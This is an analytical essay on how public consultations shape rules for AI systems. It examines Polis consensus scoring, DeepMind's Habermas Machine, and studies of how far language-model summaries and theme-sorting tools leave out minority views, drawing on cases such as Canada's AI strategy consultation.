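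Polis also shows some statements more often than others. It gives new statements a large boost, which fades as votes come in, and then favours statements with more agreement. Other things being equal, a statement with 80 per cent agreement gets 16 times the priority of one with 20 per cent. This saves participants' time but makes the scores of the least popular statements the least reliable.

Most statements in Collective Constitutional AI weren't very divisive. The median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so a small change in wording or in how participants were grouped could have decided whether some statements passed.

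### How much depends on the groups

The more groups there are, the more agreement a statement needs to reach the same score. If all groups are equally favourable, reaching 0.723 takes 85 per cent agreement in each of two groups, 90 per cent in each of three, or 94 per cent in each of five. Huang and colleagues set their cut-off by counting ideas, so it would probably have been lower if the software had found more groups. A project that reused 0.723 would therefore be adopting a cut-off that depends on having two groups.

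In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticise Polis mainly for relying on a single division into groups. They tested its method on data from 2,836 voters in the 2007 French presidential election, who had marked every candidate they approved of. Of these voters, 47 per cent, from across the political range, approved of François Bayrou, a centrist, but Polis's method ranked him eleventh of twelve candidates.

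They also deleted votes at random to test the ranking. When fewer than half the votes remained, the ranking by Polis's method became much less accurate, and when the researchers imitated how Polis chooses what to show people, it was sometimes closer to the reverse of the true order. Participants have cast about 15 per cent of the possible votes in a typical public Polis dataset, and about 14 per cent in Collective Constitutional AI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Polis, though, because 15 per cent of twelve candidates is fewer than two votes per person. Polis ignores anyone with fewer than seven votes, so there would have been hardly anyone left to group, whereas participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast about 38 votes each.

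Remesh, another consultation platform, usually starts with groups that the organisers have named in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its agreement in the least favourable group. Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates, so it ranks a statement with 95 and 70 per cent agreement above one with 80 and 80 (0.665 to 0.64). Remesh ranks the second statement higher because it compares only the lowest rates (0.70 to 0.80). Remesh can protect a minority defined by what people report about themselves, provided the organisers included that minority as a group.

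Blair and colleagues propose splitting participants in many ways instead of one. To score a statement, they take every other statement in the consultation, split participants into those who agreed with it and those who didn't, and check how well the statement being scored did on both sides. The final score is the average over all these splits, and it was far more robust to missing votes. It wouldn't give a small minority a veto, however, because if 57 people differed from the other participants on only one of 275 statements, that split could lower another statement's score by no more than 1/275.

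### Merging before the vote or after it

Suppose someone submits "The AI should correct users who repeat false claims about vaccines". In one group 85 per cent agree and in the other 45 per cent, so it scores 0.38 and fails. If an organiser had merged it with a statement about accuracy before the vote, the result might have been "The AI should give reliable health information". That could easily have got 95 and 93 per cent, a score of 0.88. But the person who submitted the original wanted the AI to correct users, and the merged rule doesn't require that. A vote on the original would at least have shown them that it lost.

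Merging statements before the vote can also help a minority. If a rule about privacy includes the exception for a child in danger, everyone who votes on the rule sees the exception, and many may accept it. As a separate statement, the exception might have seemed to clash with the popular, simpler version.

When organisers merge statements after the vote, they have to guess how people would feel about the result. In one case, Huang and colleagues combined a statement asking for thoughtful, truthful answers with another asking for honest information. Anyone who liked both would be unlikely to object to the combination. In principle, though, joining statements can lose a lot of support. Suppose two statements each have 86 per cent agreement in both groups, so each scores 0.74 and passes. If people accept the joined rule only when they agree with both halves, its support in each group could be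 anywhere from 72 to 86 per cent, depending on how many people object to both. Its score would then be between 0.52 and 0.74. With three such statements, it could be as low as 0.34.

The timing of the merge also affects the map. Ten versions of one contentious statement add ten columns to the table of votes, all dividing people in the same way. This pulls the first coordinate towards that subject and makes opinion groups more likely to form around it. Merging the ten before the vote gives other disagreements more influence on the map, and a different set of people may end up with the near-veto. Blair and colleagues' method is also sensitive to duplicates, because each version adds another split to the average. They consider this mostly reasonable because contentious issues attract more statements.

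An organiser could ask participants to vote on the original statements and the merged version together. This takes more of their time, but if the merged rule scored 0.88 and an original scored 0.38, everyone could see how much of the agreement came from leaving something out.

### Whether consensus scoring favours vague rules

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that methods like Polis tend to reward statements that are too vague to guide a model. Their main example is a principle from Collective Constitutional AI, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". Nobody could disagree with it, but it doesn't specify which qualities are good, so that is left to the model. They also object that looking for values everyone shares ignores how much the right value depends on the situation, and prevents people from learning from those who have thought about a question more carefully.

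Each vague principle that was included also took the place of another idea, because Huang and colleagues stopped adding statements when they reached 95 ideas. But Klingefjord and colleagues overstate the case a little. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the shared values that the project found, although that statement had too little support to be included.

The usual reply is that all groups should be able to accept the rules for an AI that everyone uses. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory, and should choose those principles by a procedure that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. On this view, a rule about correcting users should fail if more than half of one group doesn't want it.

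The reply is convincing for rules that change what everybody gets, but less so for the request about screen readers, which would have almost no effect on other users. A method that selected rules in proportion to their support could let such a group add a rule of its own. People can also accept a sentence without accepting what a model does with it. If both groups vote for "reliable health information" but one expects the AI to correct people and the other expects it not to, the decision is left to the model or its developer.

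Votes sometimes favour specific statements. In 2018, residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss how to improve the area. Connor lists the ten statements with the highest ratio of agreement to disagreement, and most are specific. Residents wanted fibre internet, better traffic flow on Scottsville Road (612 agreed and 29 disagreed), and a rule that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it (509 to 23).

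Polis's developers later gave the data to Claude to see whether a language model could write consensus statements. Claude summarised the comments by topic, then used its summaries to write six new comments that were likely to win agreement. One said that although people may disagree on some issues, they all want "a safe, supportive, and thriving community". None named a street or mentioned officials' conflicts of interest. Connor points out that the summary had already dropped these details, so Claude had few specifics left to use when it wrote the statements. The developers didn't test the statements on residents, and they ran the experiment in 2023 with a much weaker model than today's. Still, the residents' votes had produced concrete points of agreement, which became vague when the model rewrote them to please everyone.

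### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a more elaborate system that researchers at Google DeepMind built for this purpose and tested on people. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free and rational discussion can lead to agreement. It merges whole opinions instead of single sentences, and the people who wrote them vote on the result.

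Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. They didn't talk to each other. A round took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion, on average 65 words long and usually with reasons.
2. A language model that the researchers had trained for the task read all the opinions and drafted many possible group statements. The explainer *habermas machine* puts the number at 16.
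3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, based on that person's written opinion.
4. The software combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) identifies the voting rule as the Schulze method and explains that the four best drafts went to the participants.
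5. The participants ranked these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picked a winner.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to write new drafts, and steps 3 to 5 were repeated.
7. Participants chose between the first winning statement and the revised one.

The Schulze method compares the drafts two at a time and counts how many people prefer each. If the results form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, it compares the strongest chains of victories between drafts. The method is also independent of clones, meaning that near-identical drafts do not split the vote. This is useful because a model asked for 16 statements on the same five opinions is bound to produce some that are nearly identical.

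Unlike group-aware consensus, the Schulze method does not give a minority a veto. A draft that beats every other draft in a two-way comparison always wins, so three people out of five can get their favourite even if the other two strongly oppose it. Any protection for the minority has to come from the drafting and the critiques.

### What the participants preferred

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a randomly chosen group member who had been trained for the task and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants chose the machine's version 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements tended to be longer, at about 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't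 professionals and had no critique round.

Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view than statements written by amateurs with a financial incentive. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People might simply like a statement more after working on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked those statements higher, so the content of the critiques mattered.

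In two-thirds of the rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace people's words with merged ones. In the other third, they still preferred what they had written themselves.

### The weight of minority opinions

Tessler and colleagues measured how far each statement leaned towards the majority or the minority. For each question, they turned the opinions and statements into embeddings and placed them on a line from "agree" to "disagree". Then they calculated how much weight the majority's and the minority's average positions would each need to produce a statement's position.

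On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of its group, and the first statements gave its opinions a proportionate weight of 0.29. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. Suppose the majority's average position is +1 and the minority's is −1. The first statement would then be at +0.42 and the revised one at +0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side. The researchers think the first statement appeals mainly to the majority, so the minority objects, and the revision takes account of the objections.

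This is good evidence that the views of outnumbered people influenced the machine's statements, but much weaker evidence that their reasons and exceptions survived. A statement can also move towards the middle of the line by becoming vague. "Both sides of this debate raise important points" favours neither side, so on this measure it might give a small minority a weight of around 0.5. The measure is also fairly rough, because opinions' positions on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed.

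Participants' own views, however, moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority side gained members in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26 per cent. In the first of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When another 372 people read one another's opinions without a group statement, their groups became no more united, so something about the group statements persuaded people. Minority members who change their minds for good reasons haven't lost anything, but an organiser who collected opinions only after such a process would find fewer minority positions to protect.

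It is also unclear how the machine would work with a thousand people writing rules for an AI. The researchers tested groups of at most five, where one dissenter is at least 20 per cent of the group. They suggest that newer models could read a thousand opinions at once, but a view held by 3 per cent of people would then appear in only 30 of them. If the organiser used groups of five instead, about one group in seven would include somebody with that view. That person would have a real chance to influence the group's statement, but someone would still have to merge the 200 group statements.

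### Later tests and criticism

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tested the Habermas Machine's selection method with a small open model, Gemma 2 9B, and without human participants. It used an egalitarian measure, meant to show how well a statement serves the person it serves worst, on which lower scores are better. The Habermas-style method did worse than best-of-N, a simple method that generates several statements and keeps the one with the best score. Having more drafts to choose from didn't clearly help, as the Habermas-style method scored 15.54 with one draft and 15.55 with fifty. This fits the voting rule, which compares statements by majority preference and not by how bad they are for the unhappiest person. However, the models lacked the special training that Tessler and colleagues considered important, so this wasn't a replication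 of their results.

Another doubt concerns why participants approved the statements. According to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg think that people may trust the machine because it seems objective, without realising that its designers chose things such as the ranking method. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but few would have known that three people could outvote two at every stage.

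An AI that rewords a minority's views can also make things worse for the minority. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), junior members of a group could send objections privately to an AI, which posted paraphrases of them alongside its own arguments. The juniors wrote more, but they felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. In interviews, they said they felt less ownership of their points once the AI had reworded them, and the senior members often dismissed messages from the AI. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. Most consultations on AI rules aren't live discussions with a built-in hierarchy, as these were, but people could feel the same loss of ownership in any process that replaces their words.

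Several critics reject the aim of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Alessandro Volpe points out that Habermas never said discussions should be designed to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine simplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role in it. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that Habermas himself objected in April 2025, saying that the researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for publicity. Tessler and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They say that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement. Such a statement works in a report to a parliament, but a rule has to specify what a model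 should do.

In a related argument, Connor says that Polis's developers have redefined consensus from something people reach by talking to each other to a pattern that software can detect in votes. They talk about "surfacing" or "finding" consensus, as if it were already there and political conflict merely hid it. Connor warns of "illusions of consensus", in which people vote for similar, inoffensive statements and conclude that they agree, although the statements contain nothing anyone could act on.

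The ten statements from Bowling Green count against the broadest version of this argument, because people who had never discussed them still agreed on things the local government could do. But Connor is right that a high score shows only that people responded to a sentence in the same way. They may have understood it differently, and they had no chance to find out. A thousand strangers can't easily discuss 275 statements, so organisers will probably keep using votes. They could describe the winners as "statements that most people in every group voted for", which is accurate and doesn't imply that anyone resolved a disagreement.

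## What AI summaries leave out: the measurements

When organisers can't get a thousand people to discuss hundreds of statements, they can have a language model summarise all the statements. Several research groups have measured how well such summaries represent the people who contributed. They studied consultations on subjects like tariffs, disability benefits and national AI policy, but none tested a rule set for an AI.

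Summarising opinions and writing rules both replace many texts with a few sentences, so both can lose views that appear in only a few of the texts. Some projects also write new statements from a summary, as Claude did for Bowling Green, and anything missing from the summary is then hard to recover. But the tasks differ, because a summary can simply report a disagreement, and a list of 75 principles has room for more ideas than a six-sentence summary. The studies can therefore help identify which views are at risk, but the size of the losses they found may not apply to rule sets.

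### Early tests with Claude

*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bowling Green experiment along with several others. Claude could read only a few thousand words at a time, so it summarised the comments in batches and then merged the batch summaries. The final summary listed subjects on which residents agreed, such as traffic and public amenities. It covered "lighthearted or isolated comments" in a single sentence that left out what they were about.

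Claude also summarised the differences between the two opinion groups, and wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis". A reader can't tell from this whether the group wanted more or less help for people with addictions. A later version of Claude, which could read the whole consultation at once, wrote more clearly that one group was more in favour of treating addiction as a health issue and the other more in favour of harsher sentences for drug users.

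The researchers compared the summaries with their own analysis of the data and found that the two matched, but no participants rated the summaries. To make checking easier, Small and colleagues suggested having a language model score how well a summary represents each comment, and showing the lowest-scoring comments to the person writing the report. Later studies used the same basic idea to measure what summaries leave out.

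### Scoring a summary against each opinion

For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers built a dataset called DeliberationBank and used it to compare 18 language models. They proceeded as follows:

1. They asked ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance and how AI had changed people's lives. Three hundred Americans answered each one in their own words, giving 3,000 opinions.
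2. Five language models wrote a total of 750 summaries, each based on a sample of the opinions on one question.
3. For each summary, six new participants wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated how well the summary represented it, from 1 to 5. They also rated how informative and neutral the summary was, and whether policymakers should use it, and they compared it with another summary. This produced 4,500 sets of ratings.
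4. The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary.
5. All 18 models then summarised the original opinions, and DeliberationJudge scored each summary against every opinion that had gone into it.

The scores range from 0 to 1, and one step on the five-point rating equals 0.125 because the scale leaves room at both ends for the comparisons between summaries. The best model, GPT-5-Mini, averaged 0.622 across all four qualities, or about 4 out of 5 ("slightly good"). The weakest, a very small model called Qwen3-0.6B, averaged 0.550, or about 3.4 out of 5.

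Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. The paper treats this as a failure to benefit from larger samples. It also means a summary of 300 opinions represented them about as well as a summary of 100, which is reassuring for anyone with many statements to process.

The paper's introduction lists order bias among the problems it identifies, but the experiment that tested for it found none. The researchers gave two models lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and checked whether the summaries represented opinions near the top or bottom of a list better than the rest. The scores went up and down without any consistent pattern, which is evidence against an order effect, at least in those two models.

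### Unusual people and unusual opinions

To find out how minorities fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways.

One method counted participants as a minority only if they said they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. Because this classifies participants by opinion, it doesn't show how groups such as disabled people or religious minorities fared.

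The other way the researchers identified minority opinions was to look for rare content, using embeddings and a measure called the local outlier factor. For each opinion, software finds the 20 most similar ones and calculates how crowded that part of the embedding space is. It then divides the average crowding around those neighbours by the crowding around the opinion itself. A result well above 1 means the opinion is more isolated than its neighbours. The researchers compared tariff opinions only with others on the same side of the question, and opinions about AI only with others on the same topic. They counted the most isolated tenth of each group as minority opinions.

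The table shows how much lower the minority's average score for representation was than everyone else's.

| Minority | Question | Gap on the 0 to 1 scale | Gap in steps on the five-point rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| People who thought their opinion was unusual | How AI changed your life | About 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Opinions with rare content | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
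| Opinions with rare content | How AI changed your life | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Opinions with rare content | All ten questions, 300 opinions each | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random groups of the same size | All ten questions, 300 opinions each | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gaps are small but consistent. For rare content across all ten questions, they ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 depending on the model, so the most capable models of 2025 did hardly better than the very small ones. Random groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

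The two methods picked out mostly different people. The researchers found that, of the participants in at least one of the two minorities, about 9% were in both on the tariff question and about 10% on the AI question. If their other measure of overlap is a share of all participants, about 18 people were in both minorities on the tariff question. Choosing the two groups at random would have given about 12.

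One participant who felt their view was unusual wrote that they weren't sure whether tariffs would help or harm and that more data was needed, which is a common view. Another wrote that AI helped them ferment kombucha, which hardly anyone else mentioned, but didn't consider this a minority opinion. An organiser who checks only for rare content would therefore miss most people who feel outnumbered, while relying on participants to speak up would miss most of the rare ideas, because the people who have them often don't know they are rare.

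### What the judge's errors do to the gaps

All of these gaps are predictions by DeliberationJudge, not ratings by the people with unusual opinions. The researchers trained their own judge because general language models predicted people's ratings poorly. When they asked these models to rate the summaries from the participants' point of view, the correlation with people's actual ratings never exceeded 0.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

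DeliberationJudge did better, with an average correlation of about 0.48. On representation, its scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Only one person rated each combination of opinion and summary, so some of the remaining variation is probably personal taste, which no judge could predict. Even so, the scores are far too inaccurate to show whether a summary represents any particular participant.

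Averages over many opinions are more reliable if the errors are random, because random errors mostly cancel out. Such errors couldn't produce a gap of 0.036 in group after group. They may even make the gap look smaller than it is, since a model trained to minimise its errors tends to give scores close to the average when it has little information.

A bigger concern is that the judge might systematically give low scores to opinions unlike those in its training data, even if the summary represents them. One reason to suspect this is that its correlation with people's ratings of representation fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work. Comparing with the random groups doesn't rule this out, since they contain no more unusual opinions than the rest of the sample. This bias is less likely to explain the gaps for people who felt unusual, because much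 of what they wrote resembled mainstream opinions.

The researchers could check this with data they already have, because the 4,500 people who rated summaries also wrote down their own opinions. They could pick out the unusual opinions and see whether the people who wrote them gave lower ratings. The paper doesn't report this comparison. Until someone makes it, the direction of the gaps is more believable than their size.

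Some gap is also unavoidable in a short summary. If most people make one of three points, any reasonable summary will mention those three, and the people who made them will feel better represented than someone who made an uncommon one. The study has no summaries written by people, so it can't show whether an experienced civil servant would have done better. The instructions may also matter, because the researchers asked the models for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't ask them to include uncommon views.

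Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI can help very large groups deliberate, partly by summarising thousands of contributions. But they also acknowledge that minority views are often underrepresented, both in AI summaries and in the texts developers use to train models.

### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government department, asked the public 26 questions about the country's next AI strategy. It received about 64,600 responses from more than 11,300 participants. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used four language models to read the responses and identify common themes, and human reviewers checked and refined the results. The report includes a short summary for each of eight subjects.

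*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) compared two of these summaries with the responses behind them. One was about education and skills (2,496 responses) and the other about safe AI and public trust (2,757 responses). The 5,253 responses came from 2,861 people, many of whom responded on both subjects. Each summary was six sentences long.

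Mahajan turned every response and every summary sentence into an embedding. A participant's coverage score is the cosine similarity between their response and the closest of the summary's six sentences. For comparison, Mahajan picked six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and calculated everyone's coverage again. Across 2,000 such draws, coverage averaged 0.565 for education and 0.579 for trust. The official summaries scored 0.514 and 0.533, which Mahajan reports as 9.1 and 8.0 per cent worse than random.

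The audit counted participants as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the mean. By this measure, the summaries excluded 16.9 per cent of participants on education and 15.3 per cent on trust. Mahajan also used software to group similar responses into clusters, which GPT-4o-mini then named. Exclusion rates varied widely between clusters, and the table lists those that were published.

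| Subject | Cluster | Responses | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | AI integration in education systems | 357 | 0.3% |
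| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries largely left out dissent and presented an artificial consensus. The paper attributes this to how language models summarise and does not present it as a criticism of the consultation, which it calls ambitious and transparent.

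### Testing the audit

The overall exclusion rates are much less informative than they look. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16 per cent of scores are more than one standard deviation below the mean, so the audit would have found a rate of about 16 per cent for almost any summary. If ISED had published a far better summary that raised everyone's coverage by the same amount, the same people would have counted as excluded. The rate also depends heavily on the cut-off. On education, 31.8 per cent of participants count as excluded with a cut-off of half a standard deviation, and 1.6 per cent with a cut-off of two.

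The comparison with random responses is also biased against the official summaries. Participants answered the same questions in similar styles, often in the first person. Embeddings reflect these similarities, so two participants' responses will tend to score as similar. Each response in the audit also combines a person's answers to up to three questions, whereas a summary sentence usually makes one or two points. Mahajan planned to check the effect of style by rewording the official summary before the comparison, but the paper's main text gives no result for this check.

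Even without these problems, the difference isn't as clear as Mahajan suggests. The official summaries scored about two standard deviations below the average random draw. If the random draws followed a bell curve, roughly one in fifty or sixty would score that low, but Mahajan gives odds of less than one in a thousand. Mahajan also calculated the average distance the responses would have to move in the embedding space to match the positions of the summary sentences. On this measure, the official summary on trust was less than one standard deviation worse than the average random draw, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

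The audit also found that about 77 per cent of the key phrases in the education summary appeared in participants' responses, but only 13 per cent of participants' key phrases appeared in the summary. The software extracted 30 key phrases from the summary and 2,272 from the responses, and any honest summary of that length would leave out most of what people mentioned. Mahajan nevertheless considers the imbalance inconsistent with a good-faith attempt to shorten the responses.

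The scores for individuals depend on the embedding model. Mahajan repeated the analysis with two others, and the correlation between the models' rankings of participants was between 0.665 and 0.857. The models gave the same result on whether a participant was excluded in 86 to 91 per cent of cases, partly because most participants weren't excluded by any model. If each model excluded about 16 per cent of participants, between a quarter and nearly half of the people one model excluded were included by another. The audit therefore can't reliably show that the government ignored a particular person.

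The differences between clusters are more reliable. The same clusters did worst with all three embedding models, and their order stayed the same when Mahajan changed the cut-off. Some variation is inevitable, because six sentences can't be close to every part of the embedding space, but chance doesn't explain a range from 0 to 88 per cent. The audit's most useful finding is therefore which clusters did badly.

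Some critical clusters had little exclusion, however. The cluster on scepticism towards AI in education had almost none. A cluster of 415 responses sceptical about whether AI can be trusted must also have had little, because the other clusters account for all but about ten of the people excluded on that subject. By contrast, half of the people in the cluster on transparency and regulation counted as excluded, although the official summary opens with the claim that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and governance.

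Length may be part of the reason. Mahajan found that the shortest fifth of responses had coverage scores about 0.04 lower than otherwise similar ones, roughly a third of a standard deviation. People who used assertive language scored slightly higher. Of the 2,392 people who responded on both subjects, 154 were excluded on both, nearly three times the number expected if the exclusions were unrelated. This overlap could mean that the summaries consistently neglected certain people, or that embeddings represent their style of writing poorly. Organisers who collect single-sentence statements should be especially careful with such scores, because nearly everything they receive is short.

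### What the Canadian summaries said

A coverage score can't show whether a summary kept someone's position, because embeddings are poor at telling opposing views apart. Mahajan accepts a related limit, which is that the score will be only moderate if a participant writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement", although the summary has arguably included the point. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, and the obvious way to investigate is to read the summaries.

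The official text acknowledged scepticism. The summary on trust says that "many expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI" and wanted strict regulation and penalties. Elsewhere, ISED describes participants as divided between optimism and scepticism. Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026) reported that the results showed deep scepticism about the technology.

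But the summary on trust leaves out a more specific view. In the cluster with 88.1 per cent exclusion, people doubted that anyone could hold technology companies accountable, and distrusted the institutions meant to govern AI. According to the official summary, respondents see oversight bodies as essential. Someone who expects an oversight body to fail wouldn't recognise their opinion in that sentence, even though both are about oversight. The same could easily happen when an organiser merges statements for a rule set, if "nobody can hold these companies to account" becomes part of a rule about accountability.

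The education summary contains a similar change. It says that respondents emphasised critical thinking and ethical reasoning "over narrow technical training". According to Mahajan, the participants whose responses were closest to this sentence wanted the humanities and critical thinking to replace training in AI. The summary recommends more AI education at every level, so their demand to stop AI training became advice on how to do it well. The initial classification of the sentence as a reversal of their position came from GPT-4o-mini, which also classified four of the other five sentences as softening what people said.

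It isn't clear that AI was responsible for any of this. ISED says parts of the report were "paraphrased or taken directly" from its AI system's output, in a passage quoted in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, an article on the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. People wrote or edited the rest. The audit compares the responses with the finished text, so it can't show whether the models or officials left something out.

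The department's treatment of its expert advisers suggests that officials or their instructions may have played a part. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist (2026) compared the official summary of 32 expert reports with the reports themselves. The experts agreed that trust was essential but disagreed about regulation. Some wanted to move quickly, while others warned that broad rules would put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. The official summary presented trust as a goal that everyone shared. Geist, a law professor, had also asked ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the reports and identify the main areas of disagreement, and he found the official summary much blander than theirs. His comparison shows that a model can report disagreements when someone asks for them, though it was one person's comparison and not a controlled experiment.

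The department also published a web page, ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy*, which shortens each summary further, to a few bullet points. The bullets on trust list calls for transparency, oversight, certification, enforcement and public education, along with risks such as bias and job losses. They omit the statement that many people were strongly sceptical of generative AI, so a developer who wrote rules from that page would not know the summary had included it.

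Neither version gives the number of people who held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* used keyword counts and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 per cent of responses and language about harms in 34.6 per cent. Keyword counts are crude, since a response that calls privacy worries exaggerated still counts as mentioning a harm. But they suggest that concern about AI was about as common as enthusiasm for its economic benefits. Readers of the official report can't tell whether "many" means a tenth of participants or half, or which views were in the minority.

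### Tools that sort responses into themes

British government departments have evaluated their consultation tools more favourably. These tools don't summarise responses straight away. Consult, developed by the government's Incubator for AI, first proposes a list of themes for each question. Officials edit the list, and language models then assign each response to one or more themes. Officials can see how common each theme is and read the original responses.

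In the largest evaluation, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefit reforms. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. A score of 1 means the themes match exactly. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The evaluation concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

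The design favoured Consult, however, because reviewers saw its answer first and only had to correct it. Suppose Consult assigns theme A to a response, one reviewer adds theme B, and the other adds theme C. Consult scores 0.67 against each reviewer, but the reviewers score only 0.5 against each other. People who edit the same draft independently will often differ more from each other than from the draft, so the result doesn't show that Consult is as good as a person working alone.

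Results from a different tool show how much this can matter. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) used both methods, each on different consultations. The table compares the F1 scores for assigning themes, including those from a Scottish test of Consult that Makinson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report*.

| Tool | Consultation | Did people see the tool's answer first? | F1 score |
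|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Disability benefits | Yes | 0.816 |
| Consult | Cosmetic procedures in Scotland | Yes | 0.76 |
| CAT | Responses that people had already analysed | No | 0.75 |
| CAT | Live transport consultations | Yes | 0.93 |

The same was true of finding themes. CAT found about 75 per cent of the themes that people had found independently, and 90 per cent of those on the final list when reviewers started from its suggestions. Missing a theme is worse than assigning one wrongly, because no response can be counted under a theme that isn't on the list. The Department for Transport therefore recommends that officials spend their time checking the list of themes rather than individual responses.

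### What the tools do with rare views

In the disability benefits consultation, reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses as "none of the above", meaning that the person had made a real point that wasn't on the list of themes. According to the evaluation, this was low enough to show that the list was sufficiently complete. That is true for common views, but 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 responses in the main phase is nearly 3,200, and anyone looking for rare ideas would want to start with those.

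The other tests also provide little evidence about rare views. To check whether Consult's mistakes would change the overall findings, the evaluators ranked the themes by frequency, once using Consult's answers and once using the reviewers' corrections. Themes moved by only half a place on average, but the evaluators had left out any theme that appeared in less than 5 per cent of responses. Reviewers also added nearly three times as many themes as they removed, so Consult was more likely to miss a point than to add a false one.

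The evaluation's strongest evidence against bias is a comparison by disability. Reviewers used "none of the above" for 4.41 per cent of responses from disabled people and 4.39 per cent of responses from people without a disability, and the F1 scores were almost identical. This is a good result, and few projects have checked anything similar. But the comparison doesn't show how the tool treats a minority, because disabled people were probably the majority of respondents. The margins of error imply that about five times as many responses came from disabled people as from non-disabled people, which makes sense for a consultation about their benefits.

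CAT's developers also found no systematic difference in accuracy between demographic groups. Unlike DeliberationBank's models, CAT is instructed to look for rare themes, which its developers call "golden insights". A 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues, cited by the Department for Transport, found that language models' mistakes in sorting interviews were related to who the interviewee was, but the relationship varied by model and theme. So an organiser who finds no bias in one consultation can't assume there will be none in the next.

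None of these scores measures whether an exception has been lost. If someone writes that an AI should keep conversations private unless a child is in danger, and a tool assigns the response to the theme "privacy", a reviewer will probably agree and the F1 score will be perfect. An official may still find the exception in the original response, but anyone who writes a rule from the theme's name will leave it out.

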